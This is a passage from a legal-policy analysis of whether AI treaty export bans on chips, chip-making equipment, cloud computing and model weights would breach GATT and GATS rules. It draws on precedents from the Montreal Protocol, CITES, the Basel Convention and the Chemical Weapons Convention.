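Cambodia's case has moved slowly too. In November 2025 the secretariat gave it reforms to stop dealers from passing off wild monkeys as farmed ones. Flynn (2026), in *Cambodia was told to clean up its monkey trade*, writes that in October 2026 the secretariat reported limited progress and said it could neither confirm nor rule out fraud or corruption in the trade. The case was due before the Standing Committee in the first week of November.

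If an AI treaty's parties had the same discretion, they might suspend chip sales to a small state with poor export controls but find reasons to keep selling to a large one. The small state could then argue before a WTO panel that the treaty discriminated between countries in the same position, even though all were parties.

### Hazardous waste and the Article 11 agreements

The 1989 Basel Convention governs the movement of hazardous waste across borders. Between parties, the exporting country must have the importing country's written consent. It must stop the shipment if it has reason to believe the recipient will not manage the waste in an environmentally sound way, and it must take the waste back if sound disposal proves impossible.

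Because non-parties have not accepted these duties, Article 4(5) of the Basel Convention prohibits parties from exporting hazardous waste to them or importing it from them. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the convention has no procedure for declaring a non-party compliant.

Article 11 lets a party trade waste with a non-party despite the ban if they have a bilateral, multilateral or regional agreement whose terms are no less environmentally sound than the convention's own. The test is slightly looser for agreements made before the convention bound the party, which need only be compatible with environmentally sound management. In either case the party must notify the secretariat, but it does not need the other parties' permission.

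Article 11 differs from a compliance exemption in two ways. First, the party that wants to trade judges whether the safeguards are good enough, which is quicker than waiting for an annual meeting, but that party may be too lenient with a valued customer. Second, only the agreement has to be adequate, not the non-party's general policies. Under a clause modelled on Article 11, even State A might be able to buy chips by promising a supplier to register every imported chip, admit inspectors to the data centres that use them and forbid resale, while leaving the rest of its AI industry unregulated. Whether that is a sensible compromise or a loophole depends on how many chips State A can get elsewhere.

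Separate agreements also create a problem under the most-favoured-nation rule. If a party signs one with State B but refuses to discuss one with State A, it gives State B an advantage that State A lacks, much as the United States favoured Caribbean suppliers in the shrimp case. A party could reduce this risk by publishing a standard agreement and offering it to every non-party.

### How the waste ban affects the United States

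The United States is the most important country outside the Basel Convention. New Zealand's 2002 paper lists it with Afghanistan and Haiti as having signed but not ratified the convention, and it was still not a party when the rules on electronic waste changed in January 2025. The United States and most of the convention's parties are WTO members. The parties must still refuse to trade hazardous waste with the United States unless an Article 11 agreement applies.

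The United States is not a party to the Basel Convention, but it can trade some hazardous waste with parties under separate agreements. It made agreements with Canada and Mexico in 1986, and since 1992 it has taken part in an OECD arrangement for waste that will be recycled or otherwise recovered. Most rich countries belong to the OECD, so American companies kept much of their waste trade with them. The United States had no similar agreements with most developing countries.

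For a long time this mattered little to ordinary recyclers, because most plastic scrap and much discarded electronics fell outside the convention. In 2019 the parties agreed to bring most mixed and contaminated plastic waste under the convention's controls from January 2021, but left out clean, sorted plastic bound for recycling. In 2022 they agreed to extend the controls to electronic waste, including non-hazardous equipment, from January 2025.

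Both changes widened the ban on trade with the United States without any change in American policy. The existing agreements did not automatically cover the newly banned trade. OECD members could not agree on how to treat the newly controlled non-hazardous plastics and left each country to decide for itself. In October 2020, the United States and Canada made a separate arrangement to continue their own trade in these plastics.

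An AI treaty would probably expand in the same way, since any list of covered chips or models will soon be out of date. Each addition would extend the ban on trade with non-parties and give them a new measure to challenge, and they would have no vote on it. The example clause allows 12 months in all cases, whereas the Basel parties allowed about 20 months between agreeing the plastics change and applying it, and about two and a half years for electronic waste.

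A 1998 OECD study, quoted in New Zealand's paper, examined how the Basel Convention fits with WTO rules. The OECD saw the same possible conflict with the most-favoured-nation rule as in the Montreal Protocol's ban. It raised the same doubt about a planned amendment that would stop rich countries from exporting hazardous waste to poorer ones, and so would discriminate among the parties themselves. It considered the exceptions for health and natural resources the most relevant, and was unsure how closely a WTO panel would examine a measure that reflected the views of the international community.

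The United States, which is not a party to the Basel Convention, has brought more WTO complaints than almost any other member, but no panel has had to rule on whether the convention's ban on waste trade with non-parties complies with WTO law. That is mildly encouraging for the drafters of an AI treaty. However, most of the American waste trade that the ban stops is exports, and refusing to accept waste is easier to justify than withholding goods. A non-party that loses access to billions of dollars' worth of chips also has more reason to bring a complaint than one that has to dispose of its own waste.

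### The Chemical Weapons Convention's three schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect on 29 April 1997, prohibits its parties from making, holding or trading chemical weapons. Many of the ingredients also have peaceful uses, so the convention regulates trade in them. Rautenbach and Kumar set out these rules in *Chemical Weapons Convention*, another chapter of the WTO's 2023 volume. Both work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty. The convention lists the chemicals in three schedules, each with different rules for trade with non-parties.

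Schedule 1 covers chemical weapons, such as sarin and mustard gas, and chemicals one production step away from them, which have little or no peaceful use. A party may transfer them "only to another State Party", and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, according to the treaty text in the *Chemical Weapon Convention Act 2000* (2000), published by NACWC, India's office for the convention. No party may hold more than a tonne in total for those purposes. Both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before a transfer, and the recipient may not pass the chemical on to a third country.

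Schedule 2 contains chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in dyeing textiles but can also be used to make mustard gas. Parties may trade these chemicals freely with one another, subject to reporting. For the first three years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, they could also sell them to a non-party that supplied an end-use certificate, in which its government stated how the chemicals would be used. Since 29 April 2000, parties have been barred from selling Schedule 2 chemicals to non-parties or buying from them.

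The parties relaxed this ban on 17 May 2000, less than three weeks after it took effect. They exempted products that contain only low concentrations of the chemicals, and consumer goods packaged for retail sale or individual use. Without the exemption, customs officers might have had to apply the ban to shipments of household products.

Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. Parties may export Schedule 3 chemicals to non-parties, but the recipient's government must first certify that the buyer will use them only for permitted purposes and will not transfer them again. The certificate must also state the types and quantities of the chemicals, their end uses, and the names and addresses of the end users. The parties adopted exemptions for Schedule 3 a year after adopting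 similar ones for Schedule 2.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention; Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1999) shows how the United States, a large exporter, applied these rules. The importing country's foreign ministry, or another agency chosen by its government, had to issue the certificate. The American exporter had to send the Commerce Department a copy within seven days of shipment. One certificate could cover several shipments to the same customer. An exporter without a certificate could apply for a licence, but the department would generally refuse it. The bureau estimated that obtaining and submitting a certificate would take half an hour.

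Half an hour of paperwork is a light burden, but it provides little certainty. The OPCW's inspectors check chemical plants in member states, so once a Schedule 3 chemical reaches a non-party, the exporter mostly has to trust the certificate. The problem would last longer with AI chips, because a factory uses up its phosgene, but a chip can change hands and run for years.

Under these rules, a chemical's commercial importance matters nearly as much as its danger. The convention bans trade with non-parties where the lost business would be small, and requires only a certificate where it would be large. The example clause departs from this pattern because it would ban outright the export of AI chips, one of the world's most valuable exports. If the convention's negotiators had faced a chemical as commercially important as AI chips, they would probably have put it in Schedule 3.

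Model weights might be closer to Schedule 1 chemicals, at least for a model that could help someone build a weapon. But the OPCW's parties have agreed that, in their reports, "import" and "export" mean the physical movement of chemicals across a border. An AI treaty would need its own definitions, because a company can send weights over the internet, or rent out computing power to a foreign customer without anything crossing a border.

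### Israel and Egypt outside the convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties, and four states remain outside it. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither, according to WFUNA's *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide* (2026), written for a model United Nations conference. Israel and Egypt are WTO members, so a security treaty has required other WTO members to restrict trade with them for more than 26 years.

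No party to the convention may sell thiodiglycol to an Israeli textile company, which leaves only Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan as possible foreign suppliers. The company can still import finished goods that contain small amounts of it, and it can buy Schedule 3 chemicals if the Israeli government signs a certificate. Even strict Israeli controls on the chemical industry would not reopen trade in Schedule 2 chemicals such as thiodiglycol, because the convention has no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's exemption for non-parties that comply with its rules. State B would be in the same position under an AI treaty that copied this model.

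The convention treats its own members more leniently. In July 2022, 158 of the 193 parties had adopted laws to carry it out, and the other 35 had yet to report any relevant legislation. Only 122 of the 158 had laws covering all the basic measures that the OPCW expects. Parties' import and export figures often do not match, sometimes because customs officers do not know the rules. Yet companies may still buy Schedule 2 chemicals if they are in a party with no legislation, but not if they are in a carefully regulated non-party. Egypt or Israel could make that difference the main argument in a discrimination claim.

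Egypt could raise another inconsistency. When the American bureau wrote its 1999 rule, it also began to require a licence to export to non-parties the technology for making certain chemicals, including phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, but it exempted exports to Israel and Taiwan. The exemption covered only the technology, and the chemicals themselves remained under the same restrictions for all non-parties. Even so, a government that exempts friendly non-parties will find it harder to show that it bases its restrictions on the danger.

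Rautenbach and Kumar mention no protest from either country, but they do not discuss non-parties' WTO rights, so one may still have objected. Even if neither complained, that would be only modest evidence that the restrictions are lawful, because the trade at stake is small and a government that sued would have to argue in public for its right to buy the ingredients of chemical weapons. The respondents could also invoke the GATT's security exception, which would be a less natural defence for a treaty about ozone or waste. Parties to an AI treaty could use that argument only if they persuaded a panel that advanced AI is a security matter in the same sense.

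Rautenbach and Kumar credit the Chemical Weapons Convention's trade measures with promoting universal membership, but they offer no figures, and as OPCW staff they have some interest in that conclusion. The measures have not persuaded Israel or Egypt to join. Egypt has long linked its refusal to Israel's position outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and access to a few chemicals is unlikely to outweigh such a large concern. A state that stayed out of an AI treaty for military reasons might be just as hard to persuade, although losing its chip supply would hurt it far more.

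### What the WTO's volume says about compatibility

In a WTO book on export controls, the chapter on the Chemical Weapons Convention has only one paragraph on whether these bans are lawful. In it, Rautenbach and Kumar point out that the convention's preamble expresses a wish to promote free trade in chemicals, which they call "consistent with the spirit and purpose" of the GATT. They add that parties intend their licensing procedures to be efficient and to disrupt peaceful trade as little as possible.

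All of this concerns trade in general or trade among parties. The paragraph does not address whether a ban on selling Schedule 2 chemicals to Israel breaches Article I or Article XI, or which exception might excuse it, so citing the chapter as the WTO's approval of non-party bans would be a mistake. Flensborg's chapter on CITES is a little more specific. It names the exceptions for health and for exhaustible natural resources as particularly relevant, but it does not apply them to non-parties either.

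The trade promise that Rautenbach and Kumar describe is in Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention (unrelated to Article XI of the GATT). Subject to the convention's other rules, parties have a general right to transfer chemicals. They may not maintain restrictions among themselves that would impede trade for industrial, agricultural, medical or other peaceful purposes, and they must review their national rules on chemical trade to make them consistent with the convention.

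A government deciding whether to join would weigh this promise along with the ban, because non-parties lose access to some chemicals and parties are assured of access to the rest. State B would have little reason to ratify an AI treaty that banned chip exports to non-parties but promised nothing to parties, because the main producers could still refuse to sell to it after it ratified.

But the promise has been hard to keep. When the convention took effect, the United States and 29 other countries already coordinated their export controls on chemicals informally through the Australia Group. According to the 1999 American rule, all of them controlled 54 ingredients of chemical weapons, some of which are also on the convention's schedules. The earlier American rules let exporters send three Schedule 1 chemicals to group members without a licence but required one for every other destination,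 including parties to the convention. A party outside the group could reasonably doubt that Article XI had benefited it. Chip-producing countries already rank their customers in a similar way, and an AI treaty would have to say whether its parties may continue to do so.

A treaty's written guarantee of open trade for parties may also make a WTO complaint easier to bring. The complainant could cite it as good evidence of an advantage under the most-favoured-nation rule, and limiting it to parties is the kind of condition the rule forbids. The ban on trade with non-parties would be enough to establish a breach even without the guarantee.

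### Who can let an outsider back in

The four treaties differ in who can exempt a non-party from their trade restrictions. Under the Montreal Protocol, a meeting of all the parties decides, which makes favouritism harder but slows the decision and exposes the applicant to politics. Under CITES, officials in the country trading with the non-party normally decide. Under the Basel Convention, any single party can make an agreement with the non-party. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, nobody can lift the bans on trade in Schedule 1 and 2 chemicals, so a non-party has to join the treaty to trade in them with parties.

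That last approach would permanently shut out Territory C, which cannot join. Territory C would do little better under wording copied from CITES or the Montreal Protocol, since both refer to papers or data from a "State". Basel's Article 11 looks more promising because it allows "agreements or arrangements" with non-parties and does not expressly require those non-parties to be states. A chip-producing party that did not recognise Territory C might still sign an informal arrangement with its export-control office.

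| Treaty | What it restricts for non-parties | Imports or exports | Ban or condition | How an outsider can escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Ozone-depleting chemicals, and HFCs from 2033 | Both | Ban | The parties find that it fully complies |
| Montreal Protocol | Listed products containing CFCs or halons | Imports | Ban | The parties find that it fully complies |
| CITES | Listed animals and plants, and goods made from them | Both | Condition, close to a ban for wild Appendix I species | Its authorities issue comparable documents and the other country accepts them |
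| Basel Convention | Hazardous waste, most mixed plastic waste, electronic waste | Both | Ban | It makes an agreement with equivalent safeguards |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Schedule 1 | Chemical weapons and their closest ingredients | Both | Ban | Only by joining |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Schedule 2 | Riskier ingredients with limited commercial production | Both | Ban since April 2000 | By joining; weak mixtures and packaged consumer goods are exempt |
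| Chemical Weapons Convention, Schedule 3 | Ingredients that industry uses in bulk | Exports | Condition | Its government signs an end-use certificate; weak mixtures and packaged consumer goods need none |

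## What an AI treaty would restrict, and which trade obligations that would breach

Researchers have drafted export clauses for AI treaties, borrowing mainly from nuclear and chemical weapons law. They explain how to track chips and inspect data centres, but not how an export ban would fit with WTO rules. A ban on exporting chips or the machines that make them would almost certainly breach the GATT. A breach is much less certain for cloud computing, because WTO members wrote the services agreement to protect sellers, and for model weights, because members have never agreed whether a downloaded file is a good.

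### The proposals and their precedents

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, argues that superhuman AI could cause human extinction and that governments should halt its development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The parties would ban the largest training runs and put nearly all AI chips in data centres open to inspectors. They could transfer AI chips and chip-making equipment only with the authorisation of a technical body. Article VI sets a "presumption of approval" for sales of AI chips between parties and a "presumption of denial" for sales to anyone outside the treaty.

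The rules for equipment are stricter, and even a sale between parties needs the consensus of an executive council, which at first would consist of the United States and China. The council must consider whether the buyer might divert the machines or leave the treaty. The drafters worry that a country could join, build a chip industry and then withdraw, since a chip factory can keep producing chips for many years, while the chips themselves are useful for only a few. A party that the council turned down would have much the same GATT complaint as State A. Unlike the example clause, the draft also requires authorisation to sell non-parties advanced chips that are not designed for AI.

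The draft is more lenient on cloud computing than the example clause. Non-parties could still rent chips in the parties' data centres, where inspectors could check how the chips were used. Scher and colleagues mention a ban on renting chips or using models over the internet only as a possible further step.

The presumption of denial covers "entities outside a Party State" as well as non-party states, so it would apply to Territory C. It might also apply to Taiwan, which depends on foreign machines to make most of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections under a side arrangement, as it does for its nuclear facilities, but Article VI has no exemption for territories that accept inspections this way.

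The commentary on Article VI cites several precedents for the export ban: the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, Western controls on trade with Communist countries during the Cold War, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and recent American controls on chips. The two weapons treaties are weaker precedents than they look, because the quoted passages on weapons forbid transfers to "any recipient whatsoever" and "to anyone", whether or not the recipient is a party. The chemical convention's ban on selling Schedule 2 chemicals to non-parties would be a closer match, but the commentary does not cite it. The Cold War controls and the American chip controls did single out particular countries. This shows that governments have imposed such restrictions, but not that the restrictions complied with trade law, which the commentary does not discuss.

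*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes nuclear exports conditional on international safeguards. Parties would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that an international AI agency had found to comply with its safeguards. The controls would cover about one in 400,000 chips made.

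This resembles a compliance exemption, but Belfield describes the test in two ways. In the main argument, chips would be withheld from states that the agency has not found compliant, but in the timetable for the final phase they would be withheld from states that do not participate in the agency. State B would get its chips only under the first test. Belfield considers the objections that the agreement would encourage smuggling, divide the world unfairly and antagonise China, but does not discuss WTO law.

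Governments could also restrict chips without a new treaty, by adding them to a shared export-control list. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an informal group of 42 states, members agree on a list of sensitive goods and technology, and each government decides which exports to license. The group decides by consensus, and Völkerrechtsblog reports that Russia has effectively blocked new controls on advanced chips since 2022. The United States has instead coordinated its controls with allies such as Japan and the Netherlands. A shared list would not change the WTO analysis much, because another WTO member would still challenge each government's own licensing rule. The list would be weaker evidence of good faith than a treaty.

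### Chips and equipment under Article XI

*WTO and Export Restrictions* (Marceau, 2016) quotes the Appellate Body's definition of a prohibition under GATT Article XI as a legal ban on trade in a commodity. A law that forbids companies to ship AI chips or chip-making machines to State A plainly fits this definition.

State A would not have to prove that it had lost any chips. The Appellate Body accepts that a measure's design can be enough to show that it limits trade. The WTO's *Article XI General Elimination of Quantitative Restrictions*, a guide to past rulings, also cites a 1984 case about Japanese leather quotas. The panel in that case presumed that a quota harms other members because, even apart from any lost sales, it raises the cost of doing business and makes investment uncertain. State B could therefore complain even if its companies bought few chips.

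Replacing the ban with a licensing requirement would not avoid a breach of Article XI if officials could refuse licences. In 1950 a GATT working party examined Haiti's tobacco licences, which the government issued at its discretion, and found them partly contrary to Article XI. Five years later Haiti explained that its law required it to issue enough licences to meet all market demand, and a new working party found no breach. In 1978 a panel also accepted European import certificates that officials had to issue on the fifth working day after an application. More recently, METI recounts, Argentina lost a case over requiring importers to get government approval before they could begin import procedures. A licence with a presumption of denial is very far from automatic. Even MIRI's presumption of approval would allow refusals, so it would probably be a restriction too, although a much lighter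 one.

Informal pressure on chip companies would be no safer legally than a formal export ban. In the 1980s Japan agreed with the United States to stop its companies from selling chips abroad too cheaply. Its trade ministry repeatedly asked the companies to stop selling below cost, monitored their costs and made them report their export prices, but no law banned such exports. In 1988 a GATT panel found a breach of Article XI because the companies had enough incentive to obey and the restriction depended essentially on the government. A party that asked its chip designers not to sell to State A, and tracked every shipment, would be in a similar position.

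Article XI has some narrow exceptions of its own, including one for temporary export restrictions that prevent or relieve critical shortages of food or other essential products. This exception probably would not cover an AI treaty's ban on chip exports to non-parties, even though advanced chips are scarce and many governments would call them essential. The Appellate Body has said that a temporary restriction must bridge "a passing need", whereas the treaty's ban would last as long as the danger did. The parties would also keep selling chips to one another, which would make it harder to argue that they faced a critical shortage. MIRI's draft even lets the executive council limit chip production, so the parties could cause the shortage themselves.

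Another exception covers restrictions necessary to apply standards for classifying, grading or marketing goods. Canada relied on it in 1988 to defend a ban on exporting unprocessed herring and some kinds of salmon, but lost, partly because the ban covered fish that already met its quality standards. An AI treaty could set a technical standard, for example by requiring every exported chip to carry hardware that verifies its location, as Belfield suggests. A ban on exporting chips without that hardware would have some chance under this exception, but a ban on exporting chips that have it, just because the buyer is in State A, would fail for the same reason as Canada's. The remaining exception covers only imports of farm and fish products.

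The ban's purpose would not excuse it at this stage either, and could make it harder to defend. A GATT working party agreed in 1950 that members may not use export restrictions "as a bargaining weapon" to get another country to relax its import restrictions. The parties to an AI treaty would be bargaining for membership, not market access, so that conclusion does not apply directly. But State A would certainly cite it if the negotiators had said the ban was meant to force countries to join. The same working party thought that members could not restrict exports of raw materials to protect or promote a domestic industry. State A could compare chips to raw materials and argue that the ban protects the parties' AI companies from competition.

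### Discrimination under Articles I and XIII

Parties would refuse to sell State A the chips they sell to one another. Aaronson (2025) warns in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* that existing controls on AI chips could violate norms of non-discrimination. A treaty ban could face the same objection, since it would treat buyers differently depending on their country.

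Article XIII requires the parties to restrict their own trade similarly. They might argue that they do, because a technical body must approve and track every sale, but a dispute about apples suggests that this argument would fail. The European Community had suspended imports from Chile while relying on voluntary limits negotiated with other southern suppliers. The WTO's *Article XIII Non-Discriminatory Administration of Quantitative Restrictions* quotes the panel's 1980 finding that these restrictions were not similar, partly because one was unilateral and mandatory while the others were voluntary and negotiated. A ban on State A would differ in the same way from monitoring the parties had accepted for themselves.

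A party might also argue that the products are not alike. *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* (2021), a book chapter on AI and trade law, suggests that AI products that undermine rights or security may not be "like" those that do not, because consumers regard them differently. If so, a government could treat them differently without discriminating. This argument may help to defend import restrictions, but it is little help in defending an export ban on chips, because the chips a party refuses to sell to State A are identical to those it sells to other states.

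A compliance exemption would not remove the discrimination either, because advantages under Article I must be unconditional. In 1952 Belgium charged a levy on some foreign goods but exempted those from countries whose family-allowance systems resembled its own, and a GATT panel found this inconsistent with Article I. By the same reasoning, a party that allowed chip sales to State B because of State B's AI controls would have to allow them to State A as well, unless an exception applied. Later panels have disagreed about how strictly to read "unconditionally", so a party could contest this point. Its ban could still breach Article XIII, because it would apply to sales to State A but not to State B.

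A party to an AI treaty could not excuse a breach of its duty to State A by pointing to a promise it had made to other governments. In 1961, GATT members discussed agreements in which two governments promised each other special quotas. The GATT's executive secretary told them that such an agreement could never justify ignoring the rules against discrimination, whether for exports or imports.

Decades without a complaint would not make the ban lawful either. In 1983 a panel examined French import restrictions that dated from 1944 and that Hong Kong had not formally challenged before. It held that Hong Kong's delay had not changed France's obligations and did not amount to tacit acceptance. The same reasoning would apply to the Montreal Protocol, which has also gone unchallenged for decades.

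A panel that found a breach of Article XI might not rule on the discrimination claims. In 1989, a panel on Chilean apples said that it would not normally need to examine how a member administered a restriction that was already unlawful. It did so anyway, and applied Article XIII rather than Article I because Article XIII was the more specific rule.

The discrimination rules would matter more if the parties tried to avoid Article XI by taxing exports instead of banning them. A party could put a prohibitive tax on chips bound for State A, but Marceau reports that most experts think export duties must comply with the most-favoured-nation rule, which this tax would violate. An equal tax on all chip exports would comply with that rule, but it would hurt the other parties as much as State A. Some countries that joined the WTO since 1996 have also promised to limit their export duties, and the United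 States Constitution forbids export taxes.

Article XIII also protects goods already on their way when a government announces an import quota, and its principles extend to export restrictions where applicable. In the 1989 case, the panel held that the European Community should have admitted Chilean apples already at sea when it stopped issuing licences. The example clause's 12 months of notice should prevent this problem for the chips it covers at the start. If a treaty body later added a chip to the list without notice, shipments already under way could be stranded.

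### Cloud computing and paid access to models

Renting computing power or paying to use a model over the internet is normally a service, so the GATS applies instead of the GATT. It divides trade in services into four modes of supply:

- **Cross-border supply:** a laboratory in State A sends a training job to a data centre in a party.
- **Consumption abroad:** researchers from State A travel to a party and rent computers there.
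- **Commercial presence:** a cloud company from a party opens a data centre in State A.
- **Presence of natural persons:** a party's engineers travel to State A to set up and run a computing cluster.

The example clause mainly targets the first of these. The GATS applies to services sold online. In a 2005 decision on American restrictions on internet gambling, the adjudicators treated bets placed from abroad as cross-border supply.

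But that case was about a country that shut out foreign sellers, whereas State A would be complaining that a party's companies refused to sell to it. The most-favoured-nation rule in GATS Article II protects the "services and service suppliers" of other members and does not mention customers. If a party forbids its own cloud company to rent computers to a laboratory in State A, the service affected is the party's own, and the party has not treated any supplier from State A badly.

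The other main obligations, Articles XVI and XVII, have the same limit. Under them, a member promises market access and equal treatment only to foreign suppliers, and only in the sectors listed in its schedule. The GATS also has no general rule against export restrictions like the one in Article XI of the GATT. *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* treats import and export restrictions on services together and says that both might breach Article II, and also Articles XVI and XVII where a member has made commitments. This reading fits an import restriction such as the American ban on TikTok proposed in 2020, which would have shut out a foreign supplier, but it is hard to reconcile with the wording of the GATS when a government restricts only its own suppliers.

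State A would have a better case if its own companies used the computing power to sell something. Suppose one of them runs a translation service on rented computers in a party and sells subscriptions to customers there. The clause would cut off its access to those computers but let a competitor from another party keep using them, so State A's company would be worse off in that market than a supplier from a third country. In a dispute about bananas in the 1990s, the Appellate Body held that even rules about goods can fall under the GATS if they affect the companies that distribute them. A restriction on rented computers could affect the translation company in a similar way, so this claim is plausible, though no panel has decided one like it.

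A company from State A that owned a data centre in a party and rented computers to customers in State A might have a similar claim. The party would have to let it serve its home market on the same terms as a company from another party, or explain why the different terms were not discrimination. These claims would cover only part of the trade that the clause stops. A laboratory in State A that only wanted to rent computers to train a model would still have little protection.

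A party could also restrict cloud computing by controlling the chips that cloud companies use, as the United States now does. The US Commerce Department's export-control agency, BIS (2026), issued a rule in November to stop foreign companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on shipping chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November and requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

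The United States restricts goods in order to restrict a service. If a data centre in Malaysia lost its supply of chips because it had Chinese customers, Malaysia could complain under Articles XI and XIII of the GATT without having to prove that the GATS protects customers. The United States would then need an exception to defend the rule.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, all WTO members, out of concern that buyers there might divert them. Qualifying customers whose parent company is American are excluded, subject to reporting. A data centre in Thailand could therefore buy chips without this licence if its parent company were American, but would need one if its parent were Thai. Because the rule names the five countries, the discrimination is easy to prove, whatever the security reasons for choosing them.

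Governments can count and track chips more easily than they can monitor every computing job, so an AI treaty might work better if it were enforced through chip sales. But a ban on those sales would expose the parties to a strong claim under the GATT. Forbidding their cloud companies to serve certain customers would be legally safer, because a claim under the GATS would be doubtful, although it would require closer monitoring of who those customers were.

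Governments can also use export controls to cut off access to models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used them to force the American company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models returned on 1 July. Anthropic normally sells access to its models over the internet without giving customers the weights, so the withdrawal interrupted a service. A foreign government whose companies lost access would have struggled to show a breach of the GATS, however large the companies' losses.

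### Model weights as goods, services or neither

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. If a company in a treaty party ships the drive to State A, it exports a good, and banning that export would very probably breach Article XI of the GATT. If the company sends the same file over the internet, it is unclear whether the GATT, the GATS or neither applies.

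Downloaded weights are arguably a good, because the buyer receives a complete product that it can keep, copy and run without further help from the seller. It would also be strange to treat a file on a drive as a good but not the same file sent over a cable, since the two are equally useful and equally dangerous. The download could instead be called a service, because nothing passes through customs and WTO members designed the GATT's tariffs and border rules for physical products. In 2009, the Appellate Body held that China's GATS commitment to open the distribution of sound recordings included recordings delivered electronically. That ruling supports the services view, but it does not settle whether the recording itself can also be a good.

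Weights might also be neither goods nor services. A company that sends them abroad could be described as licensing technology or transferring know-how, and neither the GATT nor the GATS has a general rule that governments must allow this. *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* discusses a similar problem with data that governments give to AI companies. WTO subsidy rules cover a government's provision of "goods or services", and the Appellate Body has applied them to shared scientific information and rights over data without deciding which of the two these were. A panel would find it harder to avoid that choice in a dispute over an export ban, because the GATT and the GATS impose different obligations.

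State A would want the panel to treat weights as goods, because it would then have the same strong claims as it has for chips. If weights were a service, State A would have to explain why the GATS protects a foreign customer, and if they were neither, it might have no claim under either agreement. Governments' past positions would give it some help. In the late 1990s the United States suggested that applying the GATT to some digital products might open up more trade, although an American government defending a ban on exporting weights would prefer the European Union's long-standing view that electronic deliveries are services.

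WTO members put off this dispute in 1998, when they agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. They renewed that moratorium repeatedly, but it had lapsed by October 2026. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that members discussed the moratorium that month without reaching a decision.

The lapse of the moratorium does not directly affect an export ban. The moratorium dealt only with duties and left open whether transmissions were goods, so it neither allowed nor prevented bans on them. Whether governments now charge duties may matter, though. Indonesia had already added software and other electronically delivered products to its customs tariff in 2018, at a rate of zero. If it now charged duty on downloaded models as imported goods, it would be awkward for it to tell a panel that models it refused to export were not goods. A panel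 would not have to accept one member's classification, but State A's argument would be stronger if many governments started charging such duties.

If a company publishes a model's weights on a public website, people in State A can download them too, so an effective export ban would have to stop the company from publishing them at all. Such a rule would treat parties and non-parties alike, which would remove most of the discrimination claim. It would also be harder to call an export restriction, since it would stop distribution at home. It would come too late for models already released, and Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot feasibly stop people from using those.

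At this stage State A, State B and Territory C have the same claims, because a breach does not depend on whether a non-party has good AI controls or can join the treaty. The table shows how likely each restriction is to breach WTO rules before any exception applies.

| Restriction on non-parties | Likely breach | Degree of certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on exporting AI chips | GATT Articles XI, I and XIII | Almost certain |
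| Ban on exporting chip-making equipment | GATT Articles XI, I and XIII | Almost certain |
| Discretionary licence for chips or equipment | GATT Article XI, and Articles I and XIII if treatment depends on the destination | Very likely |
| Prohibitive tax on chips bound for non-parties only | GATT Article I | Likely |
| Ban on renting computing power or selling model access to customers in non-parties | Possibly GATS Article II, mainly where a non-party's own suppliers lose business | Doubtful for most customers, plausible for those suppliers |
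| Ban on selling chips to data centres that serve non-parties | GATT Article XI, and Articles I and XIII if treatment depends on the destination | Very likely |
| Ban on exporting weights on a physical drive | GATT Articles XI, I and XIII | Very likely |
| Ban on sending weights over the internet | GATT Articles XI, I and XIII if weights are goods; possibly GATS Article II if they are a service | Unsettled |

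## Justifying the ban under the general exceptions

A party that refuses to sell AI chips to State A will almost certainly breach the GATT, so it will need to rely on one of the general exceptions in Article XX. Public Citizen, an American consumer group critical of the WTO, calculates that 96 per cent of attempts to use the general exceptions in the goods and services agreements have failed. That figure understates the chances of success, because in the disputes over shrimp, tyres and seal products, the Appellate Body accepted that each ban served a permitted aim and objected only to how the government had applied it. The United States then changed how it applied its shrimp ban, and won when Malaysia challenged it again.

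### Whose lives a party may protect

The obvious exception for an AI treaty is Article XX(b), which covers measures to protect life and health. A party would argue that someone in State A with enough chips could train a model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon, or one that its developers cannot control, and that many people could die. In the tyre dispute, the panel described protecting people from dengue fever and malaria as "vital and important in the highest degree". If the danger from AI is real, protecting far more lives should rank at least as high. Article XX(b) would not cover a ban meant to save jobs or to keep the parties' AI companies ahead of their competitors.

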